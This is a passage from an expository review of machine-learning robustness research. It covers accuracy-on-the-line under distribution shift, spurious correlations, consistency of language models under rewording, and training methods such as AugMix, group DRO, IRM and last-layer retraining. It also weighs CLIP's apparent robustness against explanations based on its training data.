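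These lines are straight on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Like the logit scale, the probit scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%.

Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time. They changed the size and settings of CIFAR-10 models, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random samples of 1% to 80% of the images. In each case the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A larger network, longer training or more data from the same source raised accuracy on both the old and new images, but the gain on the new images was no more than the line predicted. Nearest-neighbour methods and random forests, which work quite differently from neural networks,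 also fell on the line. Pretraining on data from another source sometimes moved models off it.

Robustness to these shifts improved as a by-product of ordinary progress. Models still lost some accuracy under shift, so the lines lie below the diagonal that marks no loss. Miller and colleagues limited their conjecture to particular shifts and to models trained in the standard way on one dataset, and they listed shifts for which it fails. They did not conclude that developers should work only on ordinary accuracy.

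### Why anyone found this surprising

Classical theory offers a much weaker guarantee. For a model f trained on distribution D and tested on D′, the usual results take the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy may score anything from 70% to 100% on the new data. If the two sources are perfectly distinguishable, d is 1 and the bound excludes nothing. A bound like this can make accuracy on D′ predictable only by making it nearly equal to accuracy on D. The models in the table had accuracies that were predictable and yet clearly lower.

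Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical case in which such a line appears. Points belong to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, and scatter around yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A classifier takes the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The classifier's new accuracy, acc′, then satisfies

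Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so the last term is close to zero for every classifier, and all of them lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy scores about 81.5% under shift, and one with 97.5% scores about 91.5%.

The derivation also shows when the linear relationship could fail. The shift must not run along a direction that some classifiers use more than others, which is why an attacker who knows the classifiers can break the relationship. The spread of the data must also keep its shape. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. This fits the theory, though Miller and colleagues acknowledged that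 the theory does not explain why fog produces a line and simple noise does not.

### The tumour images

The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, where classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy scored from 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

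Miller and colleagues suspected that near-duplicates were partly responsible for the variation in accuracy under shift, since squares from one slide look alike. They simulated this in CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with many altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the variation far more than doing it to the training set. The unseen hospital's squares come from only ten slides, so they carry much less independent information than the same number of squares from separate slides would.

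Another explanation is underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine which features a classifier should use. Several features may work equally well at the familiar hospitals, while only some work at the new one. A classifier that will transfer can then have the same ordinary accuracy as one that will do no better than chance at the new hospital.

### How a spurious correlation can reverse the line

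A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose classifiers must tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of the training photographs. Each classifier correctly recognises some animals by shape. For the rest, it either guesses, and is right half the time, or relies on the background. The last three columns show each classifier's accuracy in new places where the background matches less often.

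| Classifier | Recognised by shape | On the rest | Ordinary accuracy | 70% match | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Guesses | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | Guesses | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 60% | Uses background | 96% | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| D | 80% | Uses background | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| Correlation with ordinary accuracy | | | | 0.90 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

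Under a mild shift, the classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy mostly remain more accurate, even though C and D rely on a feature that has become less reliable. The relation weakens at a 50% match and reverses at 10%. It also depends on which classifiers are tested. Even at 10%, a test of only C and D would show a positive relation, because both use the background and D is better at shapes, while a test of only A and C would show a negative one.

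Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that earlier researchers' choice of models had led them to miss cases where accuracy under shift falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They took ten networks trained on the tumour images from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also used a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features.

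In nearly all ten groups, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one over some part of the range. This pattern was faint among the ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy at the familiar hospitals barely varied, and obvious once the more diverse classifiers were included. Often the two accuracies rose together at first, then accuracy at the new hospital peaked and fell as accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten groups and kept only classifiers trained for ten passes, the results formed a vertical band and the downward trend was no longer visible. Wenzel and colleagues had reported such a band earlier in 2022 and concluded that they saw no trade-off.

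Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, to differing extents, on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, which resembles the cows and camels example in that it places birds on land or water backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy under shift often peaked at a different point in training from ordinary accuracy. They also proved a version of the trade-off for linear regression, in which adding a feature lowers the error in one setting and raises it in another if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough between the two.

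This evidence shows that inverse relations occur in real data, but not how common they are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. In their detailed experiment, they retrained only the last layer, on a single dataset, and methods that used extra knowledge of the task had already outperformed their classifiers at both the familiar and the new hospitals. The finding is also hard to use, because a developer who wants to stop at the peak needs labelled images from the new hospital to find it.

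Mislabelled training data can make a spurious correlation worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments with coloured handwritten digits in which colour was a better clue to the label in training than in testing. When few training labels were wrong, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together, but when many were wrong, they moved in opposite directions. The same reversal appeared in a version of the satellite dataset with noisy labels. The reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label.

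### Whether benchmarks with a line test the right thing

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that a strong line should not appear under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined do have a strong line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing methods meant to remove spurious correlations. Thus, although spurious correlations can reverse the line, the many lines in *Accuracy on the Line* may not mean that such correlations rarely do harm.

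The 70% column of the cow and camel table illustrates their point. Going by the background still helps there, since C beats A and D beats B. On a benchmark with that shift, models would score higher if they had the habit that researchers want to remove, and a method that removed it would seem to have failed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for real-world events that disrupted a correlation, such as a pandemic.

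Their criterion suits a test of whether models rely on spurious features, but it would be a bad way to measure how often that reliance does damage, because it discards the shifts on which ordinary training works well. If average accuracy is what matters, a developer whose new setting resembles the 70% column has no reason to stop the model from using the background.

However, an average over a test set can hide losses on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such losses in shifted test sets where models with higher ordinary accuracy do better overall. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used a program called OODSelect to search for a subset of a given size on which the models with higher ordinary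 accuracy did worst. They checked each subset on models not used in the search.

The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 on all 71,433 chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them (77%). In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 47% of a set of online comments, about 41% of the images from one hospital in Camelyon17, and only 6% of a set of sketches. Randomly chosen subsets still showed a positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the program that selected the subsets had not simply collected hard or mislabelled examples.

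The search was designed to find subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift, and a large enough test set offers many subsets to choose from. The check on separate models makes it unlikely that the subsets reflect quirks of a few classifiers. When the search and the check used different families of networks, the correlations weakened but the conclusion held. But nobody specified the subsets in advance. On the X-rays, they differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often certain conditions occurred. For the everyday photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, and found the descriptions inconsistent. A hospital could not yet use such a subset to decide which patients are at risk.

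A correlation of −0.60 also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. Since accuracy on the whole X-ray set rose, gains on the other 23% of images must have outweighed any losses on the 77%. Those losses could be large or a fraction of a point per model. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the rising line "is often" an artifact of averaging. In the conference version, they softened this to "can be", which their results support better.

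### Accuracy and consistency in language models

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the line for language models. The researchers tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, two settings for randomness in the output, and three versions of the text (unchanged, with unusual characters for spaces, or with random strings at both ends). A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the pairs of model and dataset, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

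Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded that robustness arises once a model masters a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it separately. This is a strong form of the by-product view, and it depends on how much of the link between accuracy and consistency is built into the measure, since a model that is always right is necessarily consistent. To allow for this, they compared each model's consistency with a random baseline, the consistency expected if its 24 answers were right or wrong independently of one another. At 97% accuracy, this baseline is about 0.97²⁴, or 48%. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent, against baselines of 33% to 54%.

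Models can easily beat this baseline because real errors are not independent. Suppose a model always answers some yes-or-no questions correctly, however they are worded, and answers the rest at random. To reach 94% accuracy, it must reliably answer 88% of the questions, so its consistency will be about 88%, against a random baseline of 23%. This 65-point gap arises only because some questions are harder for the model than others. Its consistency also rises with its accuracy, because both depend on the share of questions it reliably answers. One would therefore expect a strong correlation between accuracy and consistency even among models with no special resistance to rewording.

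The data also combine easy and hard datasets, with average accuracies from 45% to 97%. Much of the 92.4% may therefore reflect models being more consistent on easy tasks. Miller and colleagues instead asked whether the more accurate of two models on the same task is also better under shift.

The link is looser within a single task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both roughly 94% accurate, about one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Both figures are below the 88% expected of a model that either knows the answer or guesses, so both models changed their answers to some questions that they usually got right. With 100 questions, a 22-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same two models differed by six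 points in accuracy and 40 in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these cases but treat them as modest departures from the trend.

Consistency also differs from working as intended, since a model can be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed an earlier table question-answering benchmark, which measures robustness by how little a model's score varies when the presentation changes. On its financial questions, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%. The correlation between accuracy and robustness across those models is about −0.1, or 0.6 excluding Llama 3.1 8B.

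Measured robustness also depends on which parts of a response have to stay the same. In *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), eight models were told to answer questions in a clipped style. Among the six non-reasoning models, 51.9% of all responses were correct but did not both imply and follow from the text that the same model wrote without the restriction. This is weak evidence of a failure, because clipped answers leave things out, but it does mean that a model's explanation can change even when its final answer doesn't.

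Golsefid's arithmetic tests, also from 2026, include changes for which accuracy on the original problems is a poor guide to accuracy on the altered ones. The scores below for altered problems give more weight to problems whose text changed more.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
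| Padded with unneeded text | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Rewording the problems preserves the order of the models, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. Padding them changes the order, with phi4-mini, the weakest model on the original problems, beating GPT-4o mini by almost 13 points. On unanswerable problems, where the right response is to point out the fault, the order nearly reverses. The models differ most on problems with an impossible premise, which phi4-mini handles correctly 47% of the time and the other three 7% or 8% of the time.

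Four models are too few to establish a general inverse relation, and the test's design may have contributed to the one found here. Golsefid prompted the models for a final numerical answer even when the problem had none. GPT-4o mini and phi4-mini wrote out their working, which gave them more opportunity to object, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the answer. GPT-4o mini also graded all the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own. Even so, the scores on the original problems did not indicate that three models with accuracies of 89% or more would miss over nine in ten impossible premises.

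## Special training methods compared with larger and more varied data

Researchers who wanted models to do better under shift than their ordinary accuracy predicts mostly began by changing the training method. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, minimizes a model's average loss over its training examples. Rare cases hardly affect that average, and a spurious feature lowers it as much as a reliable one does. Each of the special methods tries to correct one of these faults.

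### Altering the training images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images while keeping their labels. Training on one kind of blur does not carry over to others, so Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, looked for alterations too varied for a model to memorise. Their program makes three copies of a training photograph and alters each with a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of shades. It averages the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original, because a long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable.

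The program makes two such mixtures of each photograph. Let p, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the two mixtures. Training minimises

L(p, y) + λ JS(p; p₁; p₂),

where L is the usual loss for the correct label y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average. It is zero when the network treats all three images alike.

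To keep the test fair, Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes of brightness and contrast. ResNet-50's mean corruption error still fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network's error on corrupted images fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. Its error on clean images fell only from 5.2% to 4.9%, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Random chains of operations alone reduced the error on corrupted images to 17.0%, so variety accounted for more than half of the improvement.

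Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, mixed training photographs with pictures from outside the dataset. They collected 14,230 fractals from an art-sharing site and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images generated to excite particular neurons in a network. Their program mixes each photograph in up to four rounds, each time adding or multiplying in either one of these pictures or a newly altered copy of the photograph. The label stays the same, since a fractal belongs to no class. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, and lower numbers are better.

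| Training images | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 23.9% | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| AugMix, without the JS term | 22.8% | 71.0% | 61.7% |
| Photographs plus copies in the style of paintings | 25.4% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8% | 60.1% |

PixMix helped a lot with artificial corruptions but only a little with renditions such as cartoons and sculptures. The painted copies, which resemble renditions, did best on them but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean photographs. According to the paper's subtitle, PixMix's pictures "comprehensively improve safety measures", which include calibration and anomaly detection as well as accuracy under shift. PixMix roughly halved the calibration error on ImageNet-C, but every ImageNet model in the comparison, including PixMix's, fell to zero accuracy under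 deliberate attack.

### Training for the worst group

Augmentation works when the alterations happen to cover the shift. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) starts from a spurious correlation that someone has already identified. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

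Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[L(θ; x, y) | group g].

θ is the network's parameters, and g is one of the four combinations of bird and background. The training program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high loss count for more.

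With standard settings, group DRO achieved little on two of the three tasks. One was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either training method. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and still fail on new ones. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves nothing for group DRO to correct.

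Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. They ended training early or penalised large weights, using 10,000 times the usual penalty on Waterbirds. After tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was 93.5% instead of 97.0%. Sampling equally from all four groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. On a language task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did 11 points better.

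Group DRO's improvement came with lower average accuracy, so no one would get it by accident while trying to raise average accuracy. But the method requires a group label for every training example, so it can only address faults that people have noticed and annotated.

### Looking for features that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was meant to find the spurious features by itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues pointed out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that developers usually shuffle data from different places together, which destroys the evidence of which correlations are stable. For example, if 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, while a cow's shape is much the same in both. IRM keeps the data in separate "environments", such as countries or hospitals, and looks for features whose link with the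 answer is the same in all of them.

Formally, a network Φ turns an input into features and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The IRM problem is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" shows how its constraint works in its main image experiment, which uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model must predict a label for whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

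A classifier that relies on colour should give its answer odds of 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second, and no single classifier can do both. A classifier that relies on shape should give odds of 3 to 1 in each, so it meets the constraint. Group DRO with the two environments as its groups would not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both.

Solving the constrained problem directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a penalty instead:

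minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

In this version, w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the penalty grows. For a colour classifier, a smaller output would reduce the loss in the 80% environment and a larger one would reduce it in the 90% environment, so the penalty never reaches zero.

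Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only grey images.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that IRM's success depends on having few unstable features, meaning features whose relation to the label changes between environments. They analysed an idealised problem with unlimited data, d unstable features, and some stable features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere. For linear models, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable features if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its solution also relies on unstable features, and there is a predictor that uses only unstable features and has a lower training loss than the one IRM is meant to find.

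The coloured digits have roughly one unstable feature and two environments, whereas tumour slides from three hospitals could differ in dozens of ways. Each environment rules out some combinations of unstable features, but with only three environments, many combinations still look stable by coincidence.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that scores close to the best possible on the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training distribution. But in environments sufficiently far from the training ones, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs, and if the unstable correlations reverse, it is almost always wrong. The theorem does not show that training would find this predictor, only that the objective permits it, but a method meant to cope with distant environments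 should exclude it. The same results apply to several later variants of IRM.

### The comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many reported gains came from uneven comparisons. They built a common test, DomainBed, with nine training methods and seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

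With settings chosen by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, which matches feature statistics across domains, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of three rules for choosing settings.

Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four standard datasets they compared. On the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credited a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which can also raise ordinary accuracy.

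The coloured digits, the task used to showcase IRM, are the most informative case. Averaged over all three choices of hidden environment, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method to choose its settings using labelled images from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The penalty can therefore work if its strength is set well, but accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide for setting it, because models that use colour score higher on that data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

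Group DRO's poor results in DomainBed are consistent with the Waterbirds result. The Waterbirds training data includes a few waterbirds on land, each with a group label, so the method can give them more weight. In DomainBed the groups were the training domains, which did not include the test domain, so reweighting photographs and paintings, for example, could not show the network what sketches look like. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered why anyone would expect a network trained only on realistic pictures to classify cartoons, and remarked that in practice the easiest solution would be to collect some labelled cartoons.

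### Retraining only the last layer

One of the gains that survived comes from retraining only a network's last layer, which is also among the methods that need the least compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test and 93.7% when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on grey, though only 38.4% on the ordinary test. These networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

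As a remedy, they kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set of images containing equal numbers from all four groups. Fitting a single layer amounts to logistic regression. The table shows worst-group accuracy with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
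| Blond hair in celebrity photographs | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set roughly matches group DRO, and only that set needs group labels. This also shows that, on these tasks, most of the damage from a spurious correlation comes from how the last layer weights features the network already has.

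Refitting a network's last layer fails when the network never learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could recover little about the vehicle from the network's features. The method also helps little when the style of the images changes. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 23.8% to 27.2%.

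The networks in the table had an advantage because Kirichenko and colleagues followed common practice and started from models pretrained on ImageNet or on large collections of text. On some artificial datasets, they got similar results without pretraining. But a network can only reweight features it already has, and these usually come from broad pretraining.

### CLIP and the effect of web data

OpenAI's CLIP improved accuracy on shifted ImageNet tests far more than any of these methods had. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network processes the image and another processes the text, and training makes their outputs more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such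 as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's labelled examples.

Zero-shot CLIP and ResNet-101, a standard classifier, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 88.9% and ResNet-101 scored 37.7%. On ImageNetV2, they scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Across seven natural shifts, the CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, and all had much higher effective robustness than standard classifiers.

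Radford and colleagues suggested that CLIP is more robust because it has not trained on ImageNet and so cannot exploit patterns peculiar to it. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) provides some support, reporting that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, although they stay more robust than standard classifiers. But CLIP also differs from those classifiers in its loss function, use of captions and training data, any of which might contribute to its robustness.

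Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. Their key experiment used ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet images with the text that originally accompanied them online. Models trained on these images and captions with CLIP's loss were no more robust than standard classifiers. Switching the training data to YFCC, a set of captioned photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the size of the training set as the cause. They concluded that robustness depends mainly on the choice of training distribution, and that captions help mainly because they make large datasets easy to assemble.

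*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences was responsible. But the ImageNet-Captions result is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on language or zero-shot use alone, since the models in that experiment had both.

The limits of CLIP's advantage also fit the data explanation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, except on natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than corresponding standard models. If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, it should do best on shifts that are common on the web, and cartoons are more common there than artificially damaged photographs.

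### Measuring robustness with two ordinary test sets

Researchers had calculated CLIP's effective robustness using ImageNet as the ordinary test, although CLIP was not trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ordinary test can determine the result.

Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million YFCC images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the ordinary test, the YFCC models seemed more robust because they scored higher on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The researchers then made an ordinary test from YFCC by matching captions to ImageNet's class names and setting aside a balanced sample. With that test, the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust.

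An invented example shows why. Suppose two models both score 55% on the shifted images.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on YFCC | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Trained on YFCC | 60% | 60% | 55% |

When ImageNet is the ordinary test, the YFCC model loses only 5 points and the ImageNet model loses 15. When YFCC is the ordinary test, the YFCC model still loses 5 points, but the ImageNet model gains 5. Each model looks more robust when the ordinary test is one it wasn't trained for, because it scores low on that test and then easily exceeds the low prediction based on that score.

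Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary tests together. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline is

logit β(x, y) = a·logit(x) + b·logit(y) + c,

and effective robustness is accuracy under shift minus β(x, y). On the logit scale this turns the fitted line into a plane. They estimated a, b and c from more than 100 models trained on one dataset, on the other, or on mixtures of the two. They did this once for ImageNet and YFCC, and once for ImageNet and LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images.

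| Average effective robustness over four shifted tests | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | Two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The plane also fits far better. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two accuracies together explained 98%. Adding a second variable always improves the fit to the models used to make it, so models from elsewhere provide a better test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points using ImageNet accuracy alone to 1.30 using both accuracies. On ImageNet-R, it fell from 39.80 points to 7.49, so the plane did not fully account for these models' robustness there.

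Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This doesn't change CLIP's accuracy, but the two-test result undermines the explanation that CLIP's training gives it a special ability to handle unfamiliar images, beyond being good at web images in general.

The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which rules out models trained on private data, including the original CLIP. It also assumes that the shifted tests differ more from both training sets than the training sets differ from each other. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for web-scale models, whose training data may already include sketches and cartoons.

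### Removing test-like images from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test images mainly because it was trained on similar ones. They removed LAION images that closely resembled the test images, until the remaining data were no more similar to those tests than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the reduced data did worse on some of the tests, but their overall performance remained high, so near-copies of the test images were not the main explanation.

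This left much related material in the training data. A model can learn what cartoon cats look like from thousands of cartoon cats, even if none closely resembles a test image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), also led by Mayilvahanan, removed whole styles instead. The researchers sorted LAION images into natural photographs and renditions and trained separate CLIP models on each. They found that much of CLIP's performance on renditions depended on having seen renditions in training, and they described web-scale training as creating an illusion of generalization.

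The two results are compatible. CLIP generalises well from some drawings to others, but much less well from photographs to drawings. Generalising between drawings is useful, but ordinary test accuracy already measures that kind of generalisation. ImageNet-R was meant to measure generalisation from photographs to drawings.

Another approach is to test models on images that the web does not contain. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argued that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on unfamiliar images, because blur and JPEG compression are widespread online. They created six new kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar to such models. The distortions were hard for current models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. People had outperformed models on earlier tests of this kind.

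The strongest models match people on badly distorted images, which is the best evidence here that modern training produces some generalization beyond what the training data covers. This result is hard to attribute to data alone, because these models also differ from older ones in size and training method. Matching people on such images also does not mean being accurate on them.

### What this leaves for robustness research

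Group DRO and last-layer retraining, the methods that most clearly beat ordinary training, slightly lower average accuracy but greatly improve accuracy on the worst group. A developer who cares only about average scores has no reason to use them, which leaves work for safety researchers. But both methods need someone to identify the fault and collect labelled examples of it, so they offer little protection against a shift that nobody has thought of.

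Broad training data have helped most with shifts that nobody has specified. Developers already spend heavily on such data because they improve models at a wide range of tasks, and people disagree about whether the resulting robustness should count as progress in safety. Fang and colleagues found that the choice of images mattered, not their number, which leaves some room for separate safety work. Safety researchers could look for data that cover rare but dangerous conditions, which contribute little to average scores and which developers might otherwise leave out. Collecting more data of every kind would also improve robustness, but it is one of the main ways to raise general capability, and developers would do it without safety researchers.

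## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

Ren and colleagues proposed a test of whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond general capability. They scored many models on the benchmark and on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the more capable models also scored higher on the safety benchmark. If they nearly always do, the benchmark mostly measures capability.

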